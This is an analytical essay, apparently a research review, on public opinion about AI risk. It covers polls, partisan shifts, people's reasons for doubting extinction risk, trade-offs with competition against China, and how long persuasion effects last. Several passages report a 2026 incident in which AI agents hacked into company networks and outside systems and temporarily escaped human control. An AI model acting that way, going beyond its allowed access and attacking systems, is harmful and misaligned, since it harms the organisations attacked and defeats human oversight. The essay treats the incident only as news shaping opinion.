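| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
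| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? (Reuters and Ipsos, registered voters) | Roughly 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| Names AI among three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, after summer 2026 |

The most surprising finding comes from Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, which describes an online survey of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, that ended on 5 October. By then, AI agents had hacked into company networks, researchers had resigned with warnings about extinction, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Yet about as many voters as in the previous August thought AI could put humanity's future at risk. Opinion did change on other questions. For example, the share who opposed using AI to choose military targets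 rose from 49% to 57% over the same period.

The Observatory's rise and Reuters' unchanged result can both be correct. In August 2025, 58% of adults agreed that AI could put the future of humankind at risk when pollsters suggested it, according to Government Technology. Far fewer would have thought of it unprompted. The incidents may have brought the danger to mind for people who would already have said yes to a direct question. Those people could also have gone from mildly to seriously worried without changing the Reuters total.

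Many people may not have heard of the incidents; most participants in Engagious's August dial tests had not. A persuasive story can leave national polls unchanged if too few people hear it.

A year before Quinnipiac's poll found 73%, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. The two polls asked different questions, so the four-point gap can't establish a rise. The 73% may therefore not be a reaction to the summer's events, though Quinnipiac's announcement opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents.

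The effect of the industry's calls to slow down is equally hard to detect. Politico's poll, which began the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay on slowing AI development, found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Neither result shows that Amodei persuaded anyone, because there are no answers to the same questions from before the essay.

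### How the parties traded places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about it, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were nearly even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. Roser reports that the figures in June 2026 were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats.

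The most natural explanation for the reversal is that people take cues from their party's leaders. Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, promoted AI and called warnings about it a hoax. New facts about AI are a weaker explanation, because supporters of both parties had access to them.

Other results suggest that partisanship affects answers about AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. This may have more to do with who runs the government than with AI. The Washington Times (2026) describes a survey in which the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different views two years later. It reports that Democrats have almost no favourable view of these companies, which seems inconsistent with its report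 that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year.

The partisan split on extinction risk depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, but 17% of voters on each side told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. On YouGov's 2025 list, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, probably because 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans used one of their three choices on climate change.

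University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, much as its 2022 survey had found.

### What could separate the causes?

People's knowledge of AI, their use of it, their fears for their jobs, their parties' positions and AI incidents all changed at once in 2023 and have kept changing together since. The timing of a change in opinion therefore can't show which of these caused it.

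In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. This gap may reflect age or confidence as much as knowledge. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 34% of people under 30 said they understood very well what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over.

People's use of AI and how much they feel they know about it can also change separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Yet the share who felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI went from 47% to 45%, according to the poll's trend tables. Gallup, however, found that self-rated knowledge rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, so it isn't settled whether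 the two have changed separately.

Fear of job losses fits the change in concern about AI best among young people. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs also rose, from 69% to 72%, but the share more concerned than excited fell by nine points. Fear of job losses therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless people near retirement worry less because the losses will mostly affect others.

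Researchers could separate these causes by interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording what each has heard about AI, how often they use it, what work they do and which party they support. If incidents change minds, people who heard about the Hugging Face attack should become more concerned than people who held similar views beforehand but didn't hear about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does part of this. It asked a panel some of the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026, and breaks down the answers by party and by how much people use AI. Another round that asked about specific incidents would be more informative than another headline poll.

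### Other countries

People in other countries get much of the same news about AI, but their politicians take different positions, so comparing countries could help separate the effect of events on opinion from the effect of party cues. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. AI's progress therefore does not automatically produce American levels of worry.

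The pattern by age may not be universal either. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an online survey that asked 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper reports that more than 60% called them justified, but its figures of 18% for "definitely" and 41% for "probably" add up to 59%. Agreement was lowest among those under 30 (49%) and highest among those over 60 (68%), whereas in the ABC poll the youngest Americans were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The Russian results come from a single poll, so they can't show whether opinion there has changed.

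The polling company Ipsos runs a repeated survey for Google that covers more countries. In autumn 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including Germany, India, Japan and Brazil (Ipsos, 2026). In the previous round, Ipsos used its randomly recruited KnowledgePanel for Americans, but elsewhere it used a mixture of ordinary online panels and people it found while they were browsing the web (Ipsos, 2025). A gap between Americans and Germans might therefore come from differences in recruitment. A change among Germans from one round to the next is easier to trust, provided that Ipsos recruits them the same way each time.

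## The reasons people give

Two people who are equally worried about AI can want opposite policies. One may want development to stop, while the other may want her own country to speed up so that it develops AI before a rival does. Polls that measure only worry don't show why they disagree, but some researchers have asked people for their reasons.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

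In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, and asked them to explain their answer briefly in their own words. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes and another reviewed the sorting. A comment could fit several themes or none.

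| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

These are shares of the people who disagreed, so the 8.8% who trusted in human control were only about 30 people. The participants came from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight the answers to match the population.

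The most common reason may be largely due to the statement's wording, which puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Someone who thinks this could still want strict rules for AI. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%), perhaps because many of them see climate change as the top priority.

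Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, or may have several. Someone who says we can always switch AI off might hear a good reply and then say climate change is more urgent. So the table can't show how many people would change their minds if someone answered their objection.

### Which objections later events bear on

Events can weaken the "not yet" objection more than any other. In 2023, one participant thought dangerous AI was far off because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. That argument looks much weaker after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Another participant had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years later we were all still here. The incident weakens this argument less, because it rests on the record of people who predict doom.

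Many participants also seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. This follows only if the danger will stay remote, or if there will be time to respond once it appears. Rethink Priorities suspects that some people assumed this without saying so. A break-in is evidence about what AI can do now, but not about how long it takes to prepare for something worse.

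The objection about control combines several claims. Some people thought that an AI does only what its programmers tell it to, and one argued that companies must have complete control because their chatbots refuse to produce illegal or sexual content. The incident comes close to refuting this. But the loss of control was temporary, so the incident doesn't refute the claim that people can always shut an AI down. That claim also divides the experts who see AI as a tool from those who see it as an agent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

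A few participants thought AI couldn't be dangerous without emotions or a body, but the agents carried out a cyberattack with no body and, as far as anyone knows, no emotions.

The incident is much less relevant to the two most common objections. A person who found extinction far-fetched can reasonably still think so, and nuclear war and climate change are no less pressing than before.

### Worried, but unwilling to stop

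In September 2026, after the break-ins, CBS News polled 2,051 American adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News attributes this to most respondents also believing that the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive, that it had to do so faster than China, and that AI would lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

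The explanation is plausible, though CBS News seems to have inferred it from separate answers. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, but a country can do that and still stay ahead of China only if China slows down too or if the country has a large enough lead. Unlike a poll respondent, a government has to reconcile the two wishes. Congressional staff raised the same difficulty in the 2023 briefings when they asked how to regulate AI without losing to China.

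The weight people give to competition depends on the alternative pollsters offer. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.

In September 2026, the research centre AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately rather than choose between them. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half thought the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. Even so, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats (Labow, *Most adults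 think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Most Americans seem to accept competition as a reason not to give up AI, but not as a reason to take more risks with it.

### The competition argument in numbers

A person can consistently fear AI and oppose stopping its development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a country builds advanced AI and 9% if it leaves that to a rival. Stopping alone would reduce the risk by one percentage point, but the country would give up the benefits of AI and any say in how the rival builds it. If both countries stopped, they could remove nearly all of the 10% risk.

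Someone who believes these numbers could sensibly oppose stopping alone but strongly support stopping together. If a pollster asks her only whether "AI development" should stop, her answer will depend on which kind of stop she has in mind.

The argument is strongest when the rival is more careless. If the rival's AI carried a 12% risk instead, stopping alone would make the world less safe by two points. But this assumes that the rival would carry on whatever anyone else did. If there is some chance that it would stop too, and a joint stop removes the whole risk, then:

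risk after stopping first = (1 − chance that the rival follows) × risk if the rival builds

If the rival's AI carries a 12% risk, the risk from stopping falls below 10% once the chance that the rival follows exceeds one in six. So even a person who thinks the rival is reckless should change her mind about which course is safer if she learns that it would probably stop too. She might still want better odds than one in six before giving up the benefits. Reliable ways to check whether the rival had really stopped would matter just as much. But a new estimate of the danger might not change her position at all if it raised the risk from both countries' AI equally.

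*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race to build superintelligence as a collective action problem. It gives the example of Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes others would build it without him. It concludes that stopping the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

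*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes a more hopeful case, that countries could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. It argues that countries have more room to cooperate when they expect more harm from uncontrolled AI, and cites expert statements, government actions and opinion surveys as signs that this concern is already growing. The argument holds only if the rival's government has also become more worried, which a survey of Americans can't show.

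Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand the attitude of "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She is right that a rival's recklessness doesn't make one's own AI any safer, but that isn't enough to show that stopping alone would help much.

### How much risk people would accept

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland directly asked 933 Australians about such trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the results.

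| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |
| Would you support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a delay of 50 years? | A majority would |
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect this |
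| Should the government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% chose managing risks |

The refusals in the first row are surprising. A woman who expects to live another 40 years (again an invented figure) and cares only about the length of her own life would see a 1% chance of dying now as taking away 0.4 years on average, and a 99% chance of 20 extra years as adding 19.8. By this calculation, she should accept any risk up to one in three. The half who refused a 1% risk must have had other concerns, such as their children, the survival of humanity, or whether anyone has the right to risk other people's lives. Some may not have believed in the reward.

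Support for a 50-year delay is also hard to explain by self-interest, since many adults would not live to see the end of it.

However, respondents gave up nothing by answering this way. They also had to assume that a delay would cut the risk by 4.5 points, which opponents of a delay dispute. Noetel, one of the researchers, argues for regulation in the same article. His headline figure of 4,000 comes from comparing the risk of dying on a single flight with the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so it depends heavily on the method used to convert one into the other.

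National security experts are a tougher test, since many have spent their careers competing with other countries. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a majority of those surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. "At or above" includes people who find the risk just about tolerable, so those who found it too high may not be a majority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

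### Weighing benefits, or refusing to gamble

The best argument for weighing harms against benefits is that delaying AI can also lead to deaths. If AI would help cure a disease ten years sooner, a ten-year delay means ten more years of deaths from that disease. Someone who reasons this way should change her conclusion when her estimates of the harms and benefits change enough. She might support a delay if the promised cures failed to appear, or oppose one if engineers found a reliable way to control advanced systems.

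People sometimes give more weight to less extreme dangers. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated developments that AI might bring within ten years, on scales where negative numbers meant unlikely or bad. They gave misuse by criminals 68 for likelihood and −66 for overall value, compared with 18 and −46 for AI that humans can no longer control. Perhaps criminal misuse was easier to picture. Someone who weighs risks this way may prefer better policing of AI to a ban on superintelligence.

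The argument for precaution rests on the fact that extinction is irreversible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the steps in optimists' and pessimists' arguments about AI risk, found three speakers who argued that a failure with superintelligence would leave no second chance. With most technologies, it makes sense to go ahead and correct mistakes later, because engineers learn from accidents. That method doesn't work if the first serious mistake could cause extinction, so it becomes reasonable to refuse a gamble even when its average result is good.

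Precaution would support a different conclusion if waiting also carried an irreversible danger. If humanity had a 5% chance of dying out in a pandemic during a 50-year delay, and advanced AI would have prevented it, then delaying AI to remove a 4.5% risk would leave humanity slightly worse off. (These figures are also invented, and 5% is surely far too high for a pandemic that kills everyone.) Someone who wants to avoid irreversible mistakes has to compare the dangers on both sides, which requires some of the same estimates as weighing harms and benefits.

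### Trust in companies and governments

Some people support restrictions because of who is building AI. In May 2026, big majorities of Americans thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. In the Queensland survey, 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

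Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, examined how trust and perceived risk relate to policy views. They used a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023. People rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers into scores:

- Perceived risk combined four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others were that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.
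- Support for slowing AI combined views on public campaigns and government regulation to slow it down.
- Support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

Perceived risk had the strongest link to policy views, with correlations of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans. It still had the strongest link when the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI, but this trust had no clear link to support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk.

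Bullock and colleagues also report that people who trust the government are more supportive of both slowing AI and banning some kinds, but this holds only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI. In the raw data, people who said they trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). This is because those who trust governments usually trust companies and AI as well, and such people see less need for restrictions. A campaigner who read only the paper's abstract and looked for supporters among people who trust the government would mostly find people who are relaxed about AI.

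The perceived risk score is also a poor measure of belief in extinction. The average answer on extinction was 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4, while the average on harm to future generations was 5.07. A person who dismissed the idea of extinction could still score high by worrying about the other harms.

How risky someone thinks AI is predicts fairly well whether they want to slow it down, but this correlation doesn't show which view came first. Fear may lead people to support bans. But people who dislike AI for other reasons, perhaps because it threatens their jobs, may also agree with almost any criticism of it and almost any restriction on it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, though this tendency seems to have been mild here. If people answered consistently, the average answers to "I support" and "I oppose" regulation that slows AI would add up to 8,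 and they added up to 8.3.

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causes, and Roniger's experiment left the same question open.

The same survey gives a small reason to doubt that people were thinking about competition in 2023. Support averaged 4.64 for a *global* ban on the largest data centres and 4.66 for a ban on AI smarter than humans, which was described without mentioning other countries. If people had been worried about a rival carrying on alone, one might expect them to prefer the global ban, though the two questions also differed in other ways.

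The best case for relying on distrust of companies is that it doesn't require any view about superintelligence or the chance of extinction. People can support independent inspection simply because companies profit from AI while others bear much of the risk. Evidence that companies keep their safety promises even when it costs them a lot of money should weaken this argument.

Many Americans doubt that the government would oversee AI well. Two-thirds of the Americans in the May poll doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately, and Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress. But about 61% chose state governments, Congress or the president, so most voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI but disagreed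 about which.

### Whose estimate to borrow

Most people can't check whether an AI system is safe, so it makes sense to defer to people who know more. But experts' answers depend on who is asked and what the question is. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

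Those results sound far more alarming, but the study's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in damage, which is far less severe than extinction. A reader who took both figures as estimates of "the risk from AI" would think that the experts contradicted each other. Anyone who defers to experts should change her view when their estimates change or when she learns that they were answering a different question from hers.

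How much the experts' disagreement matters to a person's position depends on how much risk she would accept. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%, and AI researchers and executives who put it between 2% and 25%. Someone who would refuse even a 1% risk doesn't need to know which estimate is right, but someone who would accept up to 10% does, because she should support going ahead if the risk is 2% and oppose it if it is 25%.

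## Whether changed opinions last

Someone who decides after a lecture that AI is too risky to build may think differently a month later, even if she has heard nothing new. Researchers have to question the same people again to find out how often this happens, and those who study AI risk rarely do. Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience only on the evening of the event. Hoes and Gilardi, Roniger, and AI Impacts report answers that people gave shortly after reading. The Existential Risk Observatory compared ratings from before and after a news item, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* leaves changes over time to future work.

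### Going back to the AI researchers

The exception seems to be Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates emailed 86 of them two yes-or-no questions five or six months later, and 82 replied. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

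Even if all 15 researchers who dropped out had said no, about 43% of the original 97 would still have reported a lasting effect. The follow-up also came before ChatGPT's release, so the excitement about AI in 2023 can't explain the answers.

The question is weak because it doesn't specify which belief changed or in which direction, so a researcher who had become surer that the arguments were wrong could truthfully say yes. People were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, which encourages polite answers. And they had to judge for themselves whether their views had changed, although Gates could have asked the original questions again and compared the answers.

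Another result suggests that many of the people who reported a lasting effect meant something mild. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes, yet 51% later reported a lasting effect. Some may have changed their minds as they thought it over afterwards, but others probably just meant that the conversation had stayed with them.

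None of the people who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in research on making AI do what its makers intend. Either stated interest doesn't predict what people do very well, or the new actions were small.

### How fast other opinions fade

Experiments on topics other than AI risk measure opinion change better, because they include control groups and participants answer the same question twice. Most of the recent ones used chatbots to persuade participants.

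| Subject | Persuader | Asked again after | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | Chatbot | 1 week | 24% |
| Moral judgements | Chatbot | 2 weeks | No sign of fading |
| British policy issues | Chatbot | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Immigration | Chatbot or human | 5 weeks | Still detectable |
| British policy issues | Chatbot | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policy issues | Human | 5–10 months | 5%, not clearly above zero |

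The first row comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026). Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made them 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the chat about pets did. A week later, when 924 of the 1,104 participants returned, the difference was 0.11. The effects of other brief online treatments of partisan hostility have also faded substantially within two weeks, according to the paper.

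Opinions changed by arguments about policy seem to stay changed longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for positions on British political issues, and more than a third of the effect remained after a month. In the immigration experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), about a third of the 5,198 participants did not return for the second survey, but those who did still showed an effect.

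*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, and most of the effect had faded by then. The study compared chatbots with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters, all arguing by text. In September 2026, just over two-thirds of the people they had tried to persuade answered again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The humans' remaining effect could be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they may have kept as large a share of their original effect as the chatbots did.

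*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an apparent exception, but its evidence is weak. The score for how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The score after a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two barely grew, from 0.107 to 0.128. Only 47 of the 53 people returned, and the difference at two weeks was only just statistically significant.

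None of these figures necessarily applies to AI risk. People have often held their views on immigration for years, while many have never thought about superintelligence. A new opinion about superintelligence could therefore be easier to keep, because there is no old opinion to return to, or easier to forget.

### Steady decay or a lasting remainder

Suppose a message raises people's average risk estimate by 4 points, and 2 of those points are left after ten days. (The numbers are invented.) If the effect halves every ten days, then after *t* days:

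effect left = 4 × 0.5^(t/10)

With steady decay, a survey at thirty days would find an eighth of the original 4 points, or half a point. But perhaps half the effect was temporary, because people were being polite or had the message fresh in mind, and the other half was a real change of view. The thirty-day survey would then find 2 points. After a year, steady decay would leave no measurable effect, whereas the real change of view would still be 2 points.

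The effect could also follow a curve in between, falling quickly towards a permanent 1 point, passing through 2 points on day ten and reaching about 1.1 on day thirty. We can't distinguish between any of these curves using only the survey at ten days, so a single follow-up is little help in predicting the long-run effect.

Telling them apart also takes a large sample. If individual risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for answers that range from 0% to 100%, then a comparison of two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about 3 points, too wide to distinguish half a point from 2 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,800 people in each group, though researchers could use fewer if they compared each person's later answer with their earlier one.

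The chatbot experiments fit a small lasting effect better than steady decay. If the effect shrank to 42% of its size each month, only about 1.3% would remain after five months, reducing the 12.9 points to less than 0.2, and practically nothing would remain after ten months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 1.9 points, and even the bottom of their range was 0.4. This is a rough check because the two experiments used different models and people, but it suggests that most of a persuasive effect disappears early and a small part lasts for a long time.

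The part of the change that lasted is also some evidence against a demand effect, since people would have little reason to still give a polite answer ten months later. A follow-up to the Harvard event could have tested for a demand effect there too, especially if someone other than the speaker had sent it.

### After a weekend of deliberation

A weekend of balanced discussion ought to have a more lasting effect on opinions than a fifteen-minute chat. In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas to discuss five subjects. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024) surveyed 491 of them again ten months later, an unusually high response rate. The researchers scored answers to the 26 most polarised proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

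| Subject | Change over the weekend | Change from the start, ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Overall | −0.27 | −0.09 |

About a third of the overall change seems to have remained after ten months. But when Fishkin and colleagues compare participants with a control group over the same period, the long-term effects on policy views appear to vanish. Even the change on health care, almost all of which seems to have remained, is therefore weak evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect.

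They argue that this needn't matter, because the purpose of a deliberative poll is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before they go back to their usual friends and news. That is a fair defence if a government consults its citizens about AI and acts soon, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that an informed public will still be asking for the same rules at the next election.

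But a year after the weekend, participants differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. People could likewise forget most of what they heard about AI and return to their old risk estimates, yet keep paying more attention to the subject. In the chatbot experiments, however, a short conversation raised donations to Save the Children on the day, but had no detectable effect when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later.

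A later poll on climate and energy gives the idea some support. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes online discussions among 962 Americans in 2021. Afterwards, participants had changed their views on 66 of 72 propositions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. The follow-up a year later concentrated on voting and doesn't report whether those policy views had lasted. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who gave it no importance, participants were 23% less likely than the control group to want one.

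This looks like people voting on the issue they had discussed. However, everyone rated climate's importance a year after the discussions, and the discussions may have changed who rated it high or low. A participant who still dismissed climate change after days of argument about it is probably a firmer sceptic than someone in the control group who had never thought much about it. Participants and control group members who gave the same rating would then no longer be alike.

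More encouraging figures come from a follow-up three months after a deliberative poll on electoral reform. Helena, the organisation behind the project, reports in *America in One Room* that support for restoring released felons' right to vote rose from 50% to 65% and then slipped to 58%, so about half the rise remained. Support for auditing elections rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. But Helena lists only the policy changes that still clearly differed from the control group's after three months. The list leaves out any that had faded completely, so it can't show how quickly changes typically fade.

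### What should keep a change alive, or undo it

Several things could determine whether a new view of AI risk lasts. Nobody has properly tested any of them on this subject, because only Gates seems to have followed up with participants.

| Influence | Why it should matter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Effortful thought | People keep conclusions they worked out themselves | Indirect, from British policy issues |
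| Repeated exposure | Each reminder restores some of the effect | Untested for AI risk |
| A group that shares the view | Friends and colleagues repeat the reasons | Untested for AI risk |
| Confirming events | They add evidence to the argument | Only polls of different people each time |
| Counter-messages | They supply the missing side | Objections lowered risk estimates at once in a small AI Impacts poll, with no later survey |
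| Party cues | People adopt their leaders' position | Only polls, in which the parties traded places |
| The issue leaving the news | Nothing brings the argument to mind | Untested for AI risk |

Psychologists have found that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much scrutiny. The ten-month study provides only weak evidence against this. Its chatbots sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less time to think of objections than human persuaders did. If so, the chatbots' effect should have faded faster than the humans', and it didn't. But the experiment didn't control how hard anyone thought, and the estimate of the humans' later effect was very uncertain.

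The effect of events would be easier to study. If researchers had warned people about loss of control in June 2026 and questioned them again in August, they could have seen whether the Hugging Face incident revived the warning's effect. People who had heard the argument might take the incident as confirmation, while those who hadn't might see only another hacking story. Researchers who already have a panel and a control group in place can run the same test after the next incident.

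A changed opinion can fade for good or bad reasons. Someone who raised her estimate of AI risk after a one-sided lecture should lower it again if she later hears good objections. Forgetting the argument is a bad reason to lower it, since the argument is as strong as it was before. A follow-up survey could separate these cases by asking people what they remember and what they have heard since.

### Why a steady average can mislead

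National polls can't replace this kind of study. Pew's figure for concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but some people may have become concerned while a similar number stopped being concerned. Concern has moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults, so at least some of this has happened.

An average can stay high when no individual's opinion change lasts. Suppose that 1% of the population hears a warning each day, that it raises their risk estimates by 4 points, and that the effect halves every ten days. Once the concern of new listeners offsets the fading concern of earlier ones, the national average settles about 0.6 points higher than it would otherwise be. Polls would show a small, lasting shift in opinion, but it would disappear within weeks if the warnings stopped.

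Interviewing the same people repeatedly would reveal this turnover but also exaggerate it, because the AI Impacts polls suggest that some people will pick a different number within minutes. Like an experiment, a panel study needs a control group. Without one, researchers will mistake ordinary inconsistency for people changing their minds and changing them back.

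## What became of changed positions where no rule was binding

Unlike a survey respondent, a legislator or chief executive who calls AI too dangerous may later have to offend an industry or give up a lead over a rival. In the past few years, several people in such positions have accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe, though hardly any law required them to act on that belief. Their later decisions are evidence of how much they were willing to sacrifice to reduce the risk.

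### Ted Lieu asks for proof

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems, called for regulation, and signed the extinction statement. In spring 2024, he told Politico that being scared was not enough. He wanted to know which threat or harm a law would stop before writing it.

Industry lobbying had grown in the meantime. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* quotes a Politico report from that May that the lobbyists were spending millions to convince Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown, and that it was working. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that IBM and its subsidiaries had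 spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress the year before, on AI and other subjects.

Lieu had been cautious about regulation from the start, so the lobbyists may not have changed his mind. In 2023, he told TIME that policymakers needed to be careful about rules that would harm innovation. He wanted a commission of experts and laws on a few separate problems. In June 2024, he told Roll Call that he remained concerned about existential risks, and he had just helped draft a requirement that a human take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. So his risk estimate may not have fallen. Like many of the congressional staff whom Orpheus met in 2023, he was worried but had no plan for the largest danger.

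His demand for a specific harm is partly reasonable, since a law has to define what it forbids. But that standard is hard to meet for a danger that governments might have only one chance to prevent. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in the same article that governments will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harm before regulating the most advanced AI.

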